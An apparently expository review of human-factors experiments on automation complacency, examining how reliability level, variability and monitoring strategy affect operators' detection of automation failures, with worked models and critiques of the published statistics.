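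An experiment with OpenMATB, the free version of the battery, was even further from testing silent failures. Its 45 participants used automation that was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable in five 6-minute scenarios, ranging from fully manual to fully automated. Only the automation of the tracking task failed, and a visual indicator showed when it did. Tracking was better with more reliable automation, as one would expect when the operator has to take over less often. Participants also tended to prefer less automation when it failed repeatedly. These results provide almost no evidence about monitoring, because participants didn't have to detect the failures themselves.

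### The 70% estimate

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of about 20 studies and estimated that an automated aid stops helping when its reliability falls below about 70%. Below that level, people with the aid did worse than people without it. Designers and researchers often treat 70% as a minimum, and the Berlin group chose 68.75% and 75% as two of its reliability levels because of it.

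The estimate is less precise than this use of it implies. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, which would put the 95% confidence interval at roughly 43% to 97%, but Onnasch and colleagues give an interval of 65% to 75%. Both intervals can't be correct for the same estimate. With a standard error of 14 points, an experiment that finds a difference between 68.75% and 75% doesn't confirm the threshold.

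The estimate also concerns the benefit of the aid rather than the quality of monitoring, and people can benefit even when they monitor badly. In Berlin, students with the most reliable alarm missed half of the malfunctions it failed to announce, but they and the alarm together detected 96% of all malfunctions, compared with 73% for students working without an alarm.

A little algebra shows why the break-even point should vary from task to task. Suppose that an aid misses faults but never gives a false alarm, and that the operator deals with every fault it announces. As before, *R* is the aid's reliability and *d* the operator's detection rate. Let *m* be the share of malfunctions that the operator would detect without the aid. Joint detection is *R* + (1 − *R*)*d*, and this is greater than *m* only if

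*R* > (*m* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

If people detect 73% of malfunctions unaided (*m*), as in Berlin, an operator who never checks the gauges needs an aid that is more than 73% reliable, while one who catches a third of the aid's failures needs only about 60%. If people could detect 90% unaided, the second operator would need an aid that was at least 85% reliable. So 70% can only be an average over the tasks in the studies, and a designer would do better to measure how well people perform the particular task by hand.

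The Berlin experiment fits this better than it fits a fixed threshold. Even the 68.75% alarm raised detection from 73% to 91%, because students kept finding most of what it missed. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that Wickens and Dixon found worse results at low reliability because some of their studies included false alarms, which teach people to ignore an aid. They still see support for a limit near 70%, because students with the 68.75% alarm looked at the gauges as much as students without one. That is a reasonable point about effort, but it does not show that the alarm failed to help.

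Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. Some of these measured checking more directly, by recording whether people compared the aid's verdict with other information before accepting it. For each percentage point increase in the proportion of silences that were correct, people accepted silence unchecked about 0.9 points more often and checked it about 0.9 points less often. Checking became more common than unchecked acceptance when less than about 60% of silences were correct. For alarms, the threshold was about 70%. Schuler relates these figures to Wickens and Dixon's estimate and argues that people choose sensibly when to check. However, the evidence on checking during silence comes from only two of the 22 studies.

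Schuler's measure may help explain why participants in the 1993 study did not respond more to the level of reliability. An operator watching the gauges sees a green light and has to judge whether it is right, but doesn't see the percentage of malfunctions the automation detects. In a high-reliability block, the automation was not making a correction for about 544 seconds. The green light could have been wrong for at most 20 of those seconds, so it was right at least 96% of the time. In a low-reliability block, it could have been wrong for at most 70 of 564 seconds, so it was right at least about 88% of the time.

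The 31-point difference in reliability thus becomes a difference of only about 9 points in how far the operator could trust the light at a given moment. If Schuler's figure applied, people with constant-low automation would have checked about 8 points more often. The comparison is rough because Schuler's proportions count separate decisions, not seconds, but it makes a small effect of level in 1993 less surprising than it would seem from the settings of 56.25% and 87.5%.

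### Whether the 1993 experiment was too small to show an effect of level

Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between their two constant-reliability groups, which probably had six people each. In Berlin, detection fell by about 0.95 points for each point that reliability rose. If the same held in 1993, detection should have been about 29 points higher in the constant-low group than in the constant-high group. Judging by the results from Banaras, detection rates among people using the same automation have a standard deviation of about 21 points. With that much variation, a comparison of two groups of six would detect a 29-point difference only a little more than half the time, and a 15-point difference about one time in five.

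Low power is therefore a better explanation for the null result than a true absence of any effect of reliability level. May and colleagues, the Banaras experiment with 120 people, and Bailey and Scerbo all found poorer monitoring at higher reliability, and the Berlin study showed a trend in the same direction. Studies with a single failure don't vary the level in this way, but people in them also detected failures less often with highly reliable automation than they had when doing the task by hand. The main contrary result comes from people who watched several displays at once and seem to have treated them as one system.

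Onnasch and colleagues also considered the possibility that people either rely on automation or don't, and switch at some threshold of reliability. This could explain why small changes in reliability make no difference. It can't easily explain the 1993 result if the threshold is near 70%, because the two levels tested, 56.25% and 87.5%, lie on either side of it.

Even if the level of reliability affects how well people monitor automation, the main finding of the original experiment would still hold. The alternating automation had an average reliability between the two constant levels. If only the level mattered, people using it should have scored between the two constant groups, but they did better than both. The difference was very large, so small samples are unlikely to explain it.

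The later experiments without a constant-low group are less able to separate the effect of variable reliability from that of lower average reliability. At Banaras, the alternating automation was on average about 16 points less reliable than the constant automation. The Berlin figures suggest that this alone would raise detection by about 15 points, and the difference found at Banaras was 17 to 20. The Berlin trend is too imprecise to show that lower reliability caused most of the Banaras difference, but the Banaras design can't rule that out. The gap in detection widened during the session, but this doesn't settle the matter, because people may need time to learn how reliable even constant automation is.

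## Where operators look, and whether looking less is a mistake

People who check automation less as it becomes more reliable may be behaving sensibly. An operator who also has to handle a joystick and fuel pumps has little reason to check gauges that the automation nearly always corrects. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued for this reason that such operators should not be called complacent. Moray developed the argument in a 2003 paper.

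### The objection

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An operator can look at only one display at a time, so every look at the gauges takes time away from other tasks.
2. The more reliable the automation is, the less likely a look is to find a failure, so the operator should look less often.
3. Even an operator who looks at the best possible rate will miss some failures that come and go between looks.
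4. Therefore, a missed failure shows complacency only if the operator looked less often than the best strategy requires.

Moray called operators *complacent* if they look less often than the ideal, *sceptical* if they look more often, and *eutectic* if they look at the ideal rate.

Operators can notice some changes in their peripheral vision, such as a warning light coming on, but a gauge failure in these experiments leaves the green light on and moves only a small pointer.

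How often operators should look is harder to establish. Research on instrument dials began in the 1950s from the mathematical result that an observer needs at least 2*W* looks a second to follow a needle that swings back and forth up to *W* times a second. People come closer to this ideal when the fast-moving dials are in the middle of the panel, so a dial's visibility matters as well as its speed. The rule doesn't transfer well to the gauge task, where the pointers waver all the time and the operator is looking for a rare shift that lasts 10 seconds.

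An ideal operator would miss failures only if the best strategy leaves gaps between looks that are longer than a failure lasts. Someone who can spare a good look at the gauges every 10 seconds need not miss any. In the 1993 study, people with variable automation caught 82% of failures while doing the same three tasks as the constant group, and their tracking and fuel scores were not significantly worse. The limits of attention therefore did not force the constant group's detection rate down to 33%, although that group might still have had good reasons to look less.

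### A worked example

Suppose that a failure stays visible for 10 seconds, that one look is enough to catch it, and that the operator looks at the gauges every *T* seconds. If *T* is 10 or less, the operator catches every failure. If *T* is longer, the operator catches only the failures that begin within the 10 seconds before a look, so the detection rate is

10/*T*

A detection rate of 33% fits regular looks about every 30 seconds, and 82% fits regular looks about every 12 seconds. These intervals are only illustrative, because nobody tracked participants' eyes in the 1993 experiment. The earlier model of random looks gave shorter average intervals, 25 and 5.8 seconds, because random looks sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps.

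Deciding whether either rate is optimal requires knowing how much a look harms the other tasks and how much harm a missed failure does. In this example, an operator who looks twice a minute catches a third of failures, and one who looks six times a minute catches them all, so each extra look per minute adds about 17 percentage points to the detection rate. The number of extra failures caught depends on how often the automation fails.

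| Condition in 1993 | Failures in 10 minutes | Extra looks needed to catch one more failure |
|---|---|---|
| Constant high | 2 | 30 |
| Variable (average) | 4.5 | 13 |
| Constant low | 7 | 9 |
| No automation | 16 | 4 |

With constant-high automation, looking more often is worthwhile only if a missed failure does more harm than 30 extra looks away from the joystick and the pumps. With constant-low automation, a missed failure has to do more harm than just nine extra looks. Moray and Inagaki's second premise is therefore correct if all missed failures are equally harmful.

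If every look also did the same amount of harm, the operator should look either every 10 seconds or never, because each extra look would have the same net effect at every rate in between. An interval of 12 or 30 seconds can be best only if each look does more harm when the operator looks more often. This is plausible, because an operator who looks away twice a minute can wait until the circle is steady and the tanks are full, but one who looks away five times a minute will sometimes have to do it at a bad moment.

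For a person who meets 4.5 failures per block, looking every 30 seconds is then optimal only if one more look at that rate would do a thirteenth as much harm as a missed failure. Looking every 12 seconds is optimal only if an extra look does not do that much harm until the person is already looking about five times a minute. These conditions can't both hold for people with the same tasks and priorities. If the harm from an extra look rises in proportion to the number of looks, a missed failure would have to matter about two and a half times as much to the variable group as to the constant group.

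Nothing in the 1993 experiment would explain such a difference in priorities, since the groups had the same tasks, instructions and average number of failures. Ideal operators in the constant-high half would have looked less and those in the constant-low half more, so the two halves would have roughly balanced out on average. In this simple model, at least one of the two groups was looking too often or too rarely.

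The model leaves out one good reason to look at the gauges, which is to learn how reliable the automation currently is. There is more to learn when reliability changes every 10 minutes, so an ideal operator might check variable automation more often than constant automation, even if the average number of failures is the same.

The experimenters also never told participants how much tracking error was worth accepting to catch one more failure. Without an exact value for that tradeoff, nobody can calculate which group was closer to the ideal.

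### Eye movements in Toronto

The 1993 researchers informally watched participants' eyes on video and noticed no systematic difference between the constant- and variable-reliability groups, though they could not rule out a small one. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson repeated the experiment at the University of Toronto with equipment that recorded, 30 times a second, where people were looking. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), they used the recordings to test whether people had looked often enough.

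Bagheri and Jamieson followed the original design closely, with 24 people new to the simulation. The automation's reliability was constantly high for six participants, constantly low for six, and variable for the other 12, starting high for half of them and low for the rest. Unlike the 1993 experimenters, Bagheri and Jamieson told participants that the three tasks were equally important.

People with constant-high automation detected fewer failures than people in any other condition. This only partly reproduces the 1993 result, because the constant-low group did about as well as the variable groups. In 1993, the two constant groups did about equally badly.

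Bagheri and Jamieson also compared the constant-high group with the variable groups only in blocks when the variable automation was also 87.5% reliable, so that everyone had two failures to find. Several other experiments lacked this comparison. The variable groups still detected significantly more failures (F = 21.9, when about 5 would have been enough for significance at the 5% level). At this level of reliability, the rarity of failures can't by itself explain why the constant group missed so many.

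The same comparison at low reliability was inconclusive. The constant-low group had the lower detection rate in 11 of the 12 blocks, but the overall difference was not significant. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published test runs from half a standard deviation in favor of constant automation to two in favor of variable automation. When the automation fails often, constant reliability might therefore have anywhere from no effect on detection to a large one.

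Bagheri and Jamieson could not find a full description of the original procedure, so they suspected that theirs differed in some detail. The instructions may have differed, which could matter because people who give the gauges equal attention will notice more of the failures and be more likely to learn that they need to keep watching. With groups this small, the results could also have differed by chance.

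People with constant-high automation left significantly longer gaps between looks at the gauges than people in the other three conditions, which differed little from one another. Longer gaps were associated with lower detection (r = −0.57), with the two measures sharing about a third of their variance.

That correlation comes from 189 pairs of scores, but 24 people in 12 blocks would have produced 288, so about a third of the eye records seem to be missing from the analysis. Each person also contributed several pairs, so the 189 pairs are much weaker evidence than pairs from 189 different people would be. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between the conditions, because the constant-high group had both the longest gaps and the lowest detection.

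Even a perfect measure of the average gap between looks would not fully predict detection. Suppose two operators both look at the gauges every 12 seconds on average. One looks at regular intervals and catches 83% of 10-second failures. The other alternates between gaps of 4 and 20 seconds and catches only 58%, because a failure that starts in the first half of a long gap ends before the next look. Regularity may therefore matter as much as frequency, and researchers could measure it from the same recordings by reporting how often people left the gauges unchecked for more than 10 seconds.

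The constant-high group's average gap increased over the first three blocks, then shrank towards those of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which they expected to develop over a long period with reliable automation. But the change in gaps over time did not differ significantly between groups. With six people per group and missing records, the rise and fall could easily be due to chance.

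The recovery did not show up in detection either. Perhaps people looked more often without noticing more failures. With only two failures per person in each block, the study could also have missed a real improvement.

### Calculating the best rate

To decide whether the constant-high group had looked too little, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated how an ideal operator would divide looks among the three windows. They assumed that each look takes one second and that the operator can look at only one window at a time. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the number of looks per second at the gauges, tracking and fuel windows, then

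*x* + *y* + *z* ≤ 1

Each task has a penalty between 0 and 1. For the gauge task, it is the proportion of automation failures that the operator misses. For tracking, it is the proportion of time the circle spends outside the rectangle, and for fuel management, it is the proportion of time the tanks spend outside their limits. The ideal operator chooses *x*, *y* and *z* to minimize the sum of the three penalties.

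Next, the researchers measured how performance on each task depends on how often people look at it. They had people look at one window at a time to the beat of a metronome, tested three rates of looking for each task, and fitted a smooth curve to the results. The tracking curve came from five people and the fuel curve from three. The fuel results varied widely because performance depended heavily on each person's strategy for using the pumps.

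The calculation gave almost the same answer for both levels of reliability.

| | Gauges | Tracking | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best looks per second at 87.5% reliability | 0.232 | 0.651 | 0.117 |
| Best looks per second at 56.25% reliability | 0.228 | 0.654 | 0.118 |
| Approximate time between looks | 4.3 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 8.5 seconds |

No real operator could keep this up, because the model makes no allowance for glances at the keyboard. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore use the ideal as a reference point for comparing people rather than as a target.

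An operator who looks every 4.3 seconds gets at least two chances to see each 10-second failure. If one look always revealed a fault, looking every 10 seconds would be enough. But the pointers waver even when nothing is wrong, and a one-second look may not be enough to check all four. Part of the difference between 4.3 and 10 seconds may also come from the smooth curve, which assumes that performance keeps improving slightly up to one look per second.

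Measuring the *proportion* of failures missed is the main reason the model seems to refute the premise that a reliable display deserves fewer looks. Missing one failure adds 0.5 to the penalty in a high-reliability block, which has two failures, but only 0.14 in a low-reliability block, which has seven. Each failure therefore counts three and a half times as much when the automation is more reliable, which cancels out the smaller number of failures.

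That is a reasonable way to give three tasks equal importance, as the instructions required, but it would make little sense in a power plant, where the damage from a missed fault doesn't depend on how many other faults occur that day. If every missed failure did the same harm, the ideal operator would look less at the more reliable automation, as Moray and Inagaki claimed. The best rate of looking therefore depends on a decision about what matters, so a researcher can't discover it from eye movements alone.

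### Whether the constant-high group looked too little

By Bagheri and Jamieson's standard, people with constant-high automation looked at the gauges too little. Their pattern of looking had the highest total cost of any group. The difference came from the gauges, where their cost was significantly above the ideal and the variable groups' was not.

Looking less at the gauges brought no measurable benefit on the other tasks, though it should have left more time for them. The conditions did not differ significantly in the estimated costs for tracking or fuel, or in actual performance on those tasks. If the constant-high group had made a sensible trade, its tracking or fuel management should have been better to make up for the missed failures. With six people per group, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, but the worse detection of gauge failures was easy to see.

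Some of the published tests overstate the strength of the evidence. The comparison between the constant-high group and the ideal has 45 degrees of freedom, which fits 46 separate records. The group contained six people, so the test treats several blocks from the same person as independent evidence. The comparisons between groups don't seem to have this problem, because their degrees of freedom match the 24 participants.

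The constant-low group and the variable group that started high also had total costs significantly above the model's ideal, although these tests have the same flaw. Being worse than the ideal is therefore too common to distinguish complacent people from everyone else. Comparing the groups is more informative, because the model's simplifications apply to all of them.

Despite these results, Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the constant-high group's poor monitoring, because the group's looking became more efficient over time. That conclusion does not follow from Moray's definition, under which an operator who looks too little is complacent even if their monitoring is improving. By that definition, the group was complacent on average, though it may have become less so.

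The improvement is uncertain, because the change in total cost over the 12 blocks was not significant (p = 0.09). The cost also fell in every condition, so people may have become better at dividing their attention as they got used to the simulation, and a general practice effect would be poor evidence about what constant reliability does.

Bagheri and Jamieson also doubted complacency because people's trust ratings did not differ between the conditions. Under Moray's definition, this doesn't settle whether people were complacent either, because an operator can look too rarely without unusual trust in the automation.

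### What an ideal operator knows

How often an operator should ideally look also depends on what information they have. An operator who knows that the automation is about to become less reliable can look more often in advance, but one who doesn't know this may look too little through no fault of their own.

In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told operators when the automation's reliability would vary. Later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that complacency is more likely when operators get no explanation of the automation's behaviour. This fits the idea that people adjust how they monitor when they have a reason to.

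It also makes complacency harder to prove. An operator without an explanation might check the gauges less often than someone who knows the schedule of failures should, yet as often as is best for someone who has only seen the gauges behave normally. A fair standard would have to use only what the operator could have learned. In the 1993 experiment, that includes the warning that the automation was not completely reliable, but not the automation's actual detection rate.

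Bagheri and Jamieson's sampling model partly avoids the problem. Its ideal sampling rate is nearly the same at both reliability levels, so operators could sample at the right rate without knowing the level. They would still need to know that the model counts the proportion of failures missed, not the number, so two missed failures can matter as much as seven.

### Looking without noticing

Eye-movement data have also linked missed failures to less frequent looking in people who monitor displays for a living. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman reported that when an automated aid failed to point out a conflict between aircraft, air traffic controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often than those who detected it.

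This supports the claim that missed failures come from too little attention to the source of the information, but it can't show that the controllers who missed the conflict had a worse strategy. Even if all of them looked at the radar equally often over a whole shift, some would happen to look less while the conflict was developing, and they would be the most likely to miss it. To separate strategy from luck, researchers would need to measure how often each controller looked before the conflict began.

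Looking in the right direction is not enough for good monitoring either. In an experiment that Duley and colleagues reported in 1997, the gauges were laid over the tracking window, and people still monitored poorly under constant reliability. If looking away had been the whole problem, this arrangement should have removed most of it.

An eye tracker that recorded only which window a person was looking at would have counted all that time as looking at the gauges. The Toronto recordings had a milder form of this weakness, because Bagheri and Jamieson treated all four gauges as one area. Someone could look at the left-hand gauge repeatedly, miss a fault on the right, and still be recorded as looking at the gauges.

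The worked example can allow for this by dropping the assumption that every look succeeds. Let *q* be the chance that a look during a failure catches it. If the operator looks at regular intervals of 10 seconds or more, the detection rate becomes

10*q*/*T*

A detection rate of 33% then fits several quite different ways of monitoring.

| Chance that a look catches the failure | Time between looks for 33% detection |
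|---|---|
| 100% | 30 seconds |
| 67% | 20 seconds |
| 50% | 15 seconds |
| 33% | 10 seconds |

The operator in the last row looks three times as often as the one in the first but does no better. Making people look more often might not help an operator who already looks every 10 seconds but doesn't take in what is there. A clearer display, or training in what a fault looks like, might help more.

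This is also a problem for Moray's definition of complacency as looking too rarely. The operator in the last row might count as eutectic or even sceptical while missing two-thirds of failures. Widening the definition to include careless looks would mean that eye movements alone could no longer measure complacency, and researchers would again have to rely partly on whether people detected the failure.

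### Parasuraman and Manzey's reply

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey accepted part of the objection by making insufficient checking part of their definition of complacency. But they argued that studies of attention directly support the idea of complacency, and they made attention central to their explanation of why people miss automation failures.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, call this explanation *learned carelessness*. Skipping a check usually does no harm when the automation is very reliable. Each time an operator skips a check without harm, skipping the next becomes more tempting, and the operator gradually comes to divide attention poorly.

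Their own experiment is a useful test because they counted checks directly and so didn't need the automation to fail. Thirty-six people worked for about 48 minutes on a simulation of a chemical plant's control room. The participants calculated how much of each chemical to order, changed the coolant in two vessels, and monitored automation that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings that were otherwise hidden. The automation made 144 diagnoses, all correct, although the experimenters had told participants it was not perfect.

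People who worked alone checked slightly more often as the session went on, even though half an hour or more of faultless automation should have given carelessness time to develop. On average, they fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses (78%). People who believed that a partner was monitoring the same automation and shared responsibility for it fully checked only 85 (59%), and their checking declined slightly over time.

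The result for people working alone counts against rapid learned carelessness, at least in a task that involves a check about every 20 seconds. Carelessness could still develop slowly, over weeks, in a real control room. The task also differs from watching gauges because each new diagnosis prompted the operator to decide whether to check it. In the 1993 experiment, people had no such prompt and had to decide for themselves when to look at the gauges.

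People check less when they have a partner, which suggests that they adjust their checking to how much they think it matters. That could be sensible if the partner really does check. But even when Cymek and colleagues counted a diagnosis as checked if either partner had checked it, the pairs averaged 125, not significantly more than one person working alone. The drop in each person's checking nearly offset the checks that the second person added.

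Counting checks makes it easier to set a standard, because the experimenter knows exactly which readings are needed to verify each diagnosis. But the count doesn't show how many diagnoses an ideal operator would verify. An operator with two other tasks and automation that is nearly always right might do best by checking 78% of them. The objection therefore applies to this measure too, even though it doesn't rely on inferring checks from missed failures.

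### Which comparisons the objection affects most

Moray and Inagaki's objection is strongest against comparisons between automated and manual monitoring. In the worked example, an operator must look about four extra times to catch one more fault without automation, and 30 extra times with constant-high automation. An ideal operator would therefore look less when the automation is helping, and might miss a larger share of the failures. Poorer detection than in the manual baseline still matters to system designers, but it does not by itself prove that the operator did anything wrong.

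By the same reasoning, people may detect fewer failures as reliability rises partly because they are responding reasonably to there being less to find. But the people Foroughi and colleagues tested did not adjust in this way and looked about equally at all their displays. If all the displays had the same number of events, the 70% reliable one had six times as many errors to catch as the 95% reliable one. An ideal operator would have favoured the least reliable display if all errors were equally serious and equally easy to see, so these people seem to have used a simple rule instead of calculating where a look would do most good.

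The difference between constant and variable reliability is harder to explain as sensible behaviour. The 1993 experiment gave both groups the same average number of failures. In the Toronto experiment, people with variable automation did better even in blocks where both groups had only two failures, and the constant-high group did not make up for its missed failures by performing better elsewhere. People with variable automation might still be right to look somewhat more, because they have to keep track of changing reliability, but nobody has calculated how much more.

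An experiment could fix the standard in advance by paying people a set amount for each failure they catch and deducting a set amount for tracking and fuel errors. The researchers would first measure how each participant's performance depends on how often they look, as the Toronto group did with the metronome, and calculate the most profitable rate for that person. They would then compare this rate with how often the person looked under constant and variable reliability. If people with constant automation earned less than they could have by looking more often, while people with variable automation earned close to their maximum, the first group could fairly be called complacent in Moray's sense.

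## Why changing reliability might keep people watching

Any explanation of the 1993 experiments has to account for three results. Among people who had other tasks to do, those using automation with alternating reliability caught more failures than either group using automation with constant reliability. The two constant-reliability groups did about equally badly. People with no other tasks caught nearly every failure.

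The first result is the hardest to explain, because if only the level of reliability mattered, the alternating group would fall between the two constant groups. The second is the least certain, since most later experiments found that people monitored less well when reliability was high.

The table compares what five explanations predict. Some entries are inferences, because the people who proposed these explanations did not apply them to every condition.

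| Explanation | Alternating or constant reliability, with other tasks | Constantly high or constantly low | Monitoring as the only task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early commitment: people form a fixed view of automation that always behaves the same way | Alternating better than both | Little difference | Some misses |
| Learning not to respond: each automatic correction teaches people to leave the gauges alone | Alternating in between | Low better | Few misses, if people have time to read the lights |
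| Estimated reliability or trust: people check less when they think the automation works well | Alternating in between | Low better | Few misses, because checking costs nothing |
| Keeping up with change: people check more when what they know goes out of date | Alternating better than both | Depends on what else affects checking | Few misses |
| Mind wandering: people's thoughts drift when the automation works well | Alternating in between | Low better | Many misses |
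| *Result in 1993* | *Alternating better than both* | *No measurable difference* | *Few misses* |

### Early commitment

The 1993 researchers based their prediction on Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*, a mindset that forms when a person first encounters a device in a particular setting and grows stronger each time they encounter it again in the same way. As Parasuraman and colleagues summarise her work, routine, repetition and extremes of workload all encourage this mindset, and an automated cockpit can have all three.

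Parasuraman and colleagues reasoned that people whose automation had constant reliability would soon settle on a view of how well it worked and stop questioning it, while people whose automation varied in reliability would stay open-minded and so keep checking it. They expected the groups to diverge only gradually, because people need repeated experience to become committed to a view.

The gap did widen, roughly as they predicted. Langer's idea could also explain why constantly low reliability was no better than constantly high, since both are equally repetitive. But it implies only that people will have a fixed view of the automation, not that the view will be favourable. Someone who decides early on that the automation is poor, and never reconsiders, has good reason to keep watching it. To explain why the constant-low group watched so badly, we also have to assume that they thought well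 of their automation, which they may have done if they overlooked most of its misses.

The single-task result also fits this explanation poorly. Watching only four gauges is routine and repetitive, and the workload is probably close to the low extreme, so these people should have been likely to form a commitment. Yet they caught nearly every failure. Perhaps they did commit themselves to a view of the automation but kept looking at the gauges because there was nothing else to look at. If so, the commitment does harm only when people have another task to attend to.

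None of the monitoring experiments described so far measured the commitment itself. Parasuraman and colleagues inferred it from key presses, which are also the result it is supposed to explain. The Complacency-Potential Rating Scale measures general attitudes, so it can't show whether someone has made up their mind about these particular gauges. A trust rating comes closer, but it measures how favourable a person's view is, not how fixed it is. Two people can both rate their trust at seven out of ten even if one would change that rating after a single failure and the other would keep it after five.

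Experimenters could measure that resistance directly. Halfway through a session, they could show everyone the same record of recent failures and ask how many failures each person expected in the next ten minutes. If constant reliability produces a commitment, people in the constant groups should revise their expectations less than people in the variable group who started with the same expectations.

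### Learning not to respond

Complacency might not require any belief about the automation. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) argued in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* that researchers knew a good deal about when complacency occurs but had little theory to explain it. They built a computer model of an operator to fill that gap.

A connectionist model is a network of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Some units represent what a person perceives and others what the person does. Learning consists of small changes to the connections that make a given input more or less likely to produce a given action.

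In Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Farrell and his later collaborators summarise the argument of the 2000 paper. Operators learn not to respond when automation is present, and in more complex settings they have to share their learning among several tasks. A bare version of the first idea, which is much simpler than a full model, would work like this for the gauges:

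1. A pointer shifts, which activates an input unit. A connection links this unit to an output unit for pressing the key.
2. If the automation detects the shift, the operator does nothing and the connection gets weaker.
3. If the automation misses the shift and the operator presses the key, the connection gets stronger.
4. If the operator misses it too, there is no feedback and the connection stays as it was.

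Suppose the connection has a strength between 0 and 1. Each automatic correction moves it a tenth of the way towards 0, and each failure the operator catches moves it a tenth of the way towards 1. An operator who has just practised by hand might start at 0.9. After seven automatic corrections the strength is down to 0.43, and catching one failure raises it only to 0.49. A high-reliability block has seven corrections for every failure, so the operator gets far more practice at doing nothing than at responding.

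This explains complacency in general, but not the advantage of alternating reliability. If operators learned from every failure, the strength would settle on average at the proportion of malfunctions that need a response, which is about 0.13 with constant-high automation and 0.44 with constant-low. With alternating automation, it would eventually swing between about 0.17 and 0.39, so the alternating group should have done worse than the constant-low group.

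Assuming that operators learn only from the failures they catch doesn't explain the difference between the groups. If the chance of catching a failure equals the strength of the connection, the strength tends to fall at any reliability above 50%, because the automation's corrections outnumber the operator's catches. That would explain why even the constant-low group did badly. But the alternating automation was also always above 50% reliable, so the connection should have weakened for its users too.

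Farrell and Lewandowsky report that their model reproduces the effect of variable reliability, so it must do something that the bare version does not. They report that it also reproduces basic complacency and the effects of task complexity and of handing control back to the operator from time to time. Reproducing four results with one model is an achievement, but a modeller who already knows the results can choose a design that produces them. Correctly predicting the effect of a new pattern of reliability, such as a slow drift, would be stronger evidence.

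Sharing learning among tasks can explain the effect of competing tasks only if it slows learning to respond more than learning not to respond. An operator with three tasks who simply learned a third as fast about each would be slower to learn both. The difference could arise because people busy with the joystick miss the failures that would have taught them to respond, while the automatic corrections that teach them not to respond continue whether or not anyone responds.

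It may also matter whether people notice the lights. A shifted pointer needs a response under a green light but not under a red one. A network with separate inputs for the pointer and the light could learn both rules and respond correctly every time. Someone watching only the gauges has time to check both, but someone who glances over from the fuel tanks may notice only that a pointer has moved, which usually means the automation is already dealing with it.

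### How people learn an automated aid's reliability

Strickland and colleagues studied learning more directly by asking people after every decision how reliable they thought the automation was. They reanalysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which students at the University of Western Australia classified ships on a computer map into six types. After choosing a type, the student saw an automated recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The computer then showed the correct answer, and the student used a slider to estimate the probability that the automation's next classification would be correct.

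The second experiment is the most relevant. One group used an aid that was 75% reliable throughout, while two other groups used aids that switched between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions. All three aids had the same average reliability, so a difference in average reliability can't explain any difference between the constant and variable groups, as it could in several of the gauge experiments. Nobody told the students that the reliability would change.

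Students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The most recent outcome had a large effect on their estimates. To find out what kind of learning produced this pattern, Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each of 240 students, after excluding 20 others who did not seem to take the ratings seriously.

In the simplest successful model, the *delta rule*, people correct their estimate by a fraction of their latest error:

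new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the error that the person corrects. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 70%, one correct recommendation raises the estimate to 73% and a second raises it to 75.7%. A wrong one then lowers it to 68.1%. Outcomes count for less as they get older, but this happens slowly when the learning rate is low.

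A version with two learning rates fitted better. In this *two-kernel* rule, the person keeps one estimate that changes slowly and another that changes quickly. They normally use the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, since a large difference suggests that the automation has changed. The table applies the rule to five outcomes, using the average values fitted to the group that started at 95%, which were learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 30 percentage points.

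| Automation's recommendation | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Estimate the person gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| Right | 71% | 81% | 10 | 71% |
| Right | 72% | 87% | 16 | 72% |
| Wrong | 70% | 57% | 13 | 70% |
| Wrong | 68% | 37% | 31 | 37% |
| Right | 69% | 59% | 10 | 69% |

The first error barely changes the estimate, but a second in a row almost halves it, and a single success then restores it. The rule can therefore react strongly to recent events while still learning slowly over many decisions, which a single learning rate could not do well.

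The two-kernel rule fitted best overall in seven of the eight groups, and in the eighth once Strickland and colleagues left out one student with unusual answers. A model in which people treat reliability as unchanging and weight all past outcomes equally fitted badly. This suggests that, after a long run of good performance, people react to a change faster than that model predicts.

Individuals varied a great deal, however, and a model with no learning best fitted some students' estimates. Someone who forms a firm view at the start and keeps it should show the same pattern. The percentages below leave out the 17% of students for whom no model was clearly best.

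| Experiment | Aid's reliability in successive sets of 40 decisions | Students whose estimates fitted best with no learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 75, 75% | 21% |
| 1 | 60, 75, 75% | 30% |
| 2 | 75, 75, 75, 75% | 13% |
| 2 | 95, 55, 95, 55% | 7% |
| 2 | 55, 95, 55, 95% | 17% |
| 3 | 90, 70, 90, 90% | 47% |
| 3 | 90, 50, 90, 90% | 26% |
| 3 | 90, 30, 90, 90% | 4% |

In the second experiment, constant reliability did not produce noticeably more of these students than changing reliability did. The percentages are consistent with three of 23 students in the constant group, and two of 27 and four of 23 in the other two groups. The fitted learning rates also did not differ substantially among the three groups. These results show no sign that constant reliability closes people's minds.

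The third experiment seems to give more support to the idea of early commitment. Students were told at the start that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. Nearly half of those whose aid temporarily dropped to 70% seem never to have revised that estimate, while almost everyone whose aid dropped to 30% did. But keeping the original estimate was sensible with the smaller drop, since it was correct for three-quarters of the session. A model with no learning will fit well when there is little to learn, whether or not the person has committed to an early estimate.

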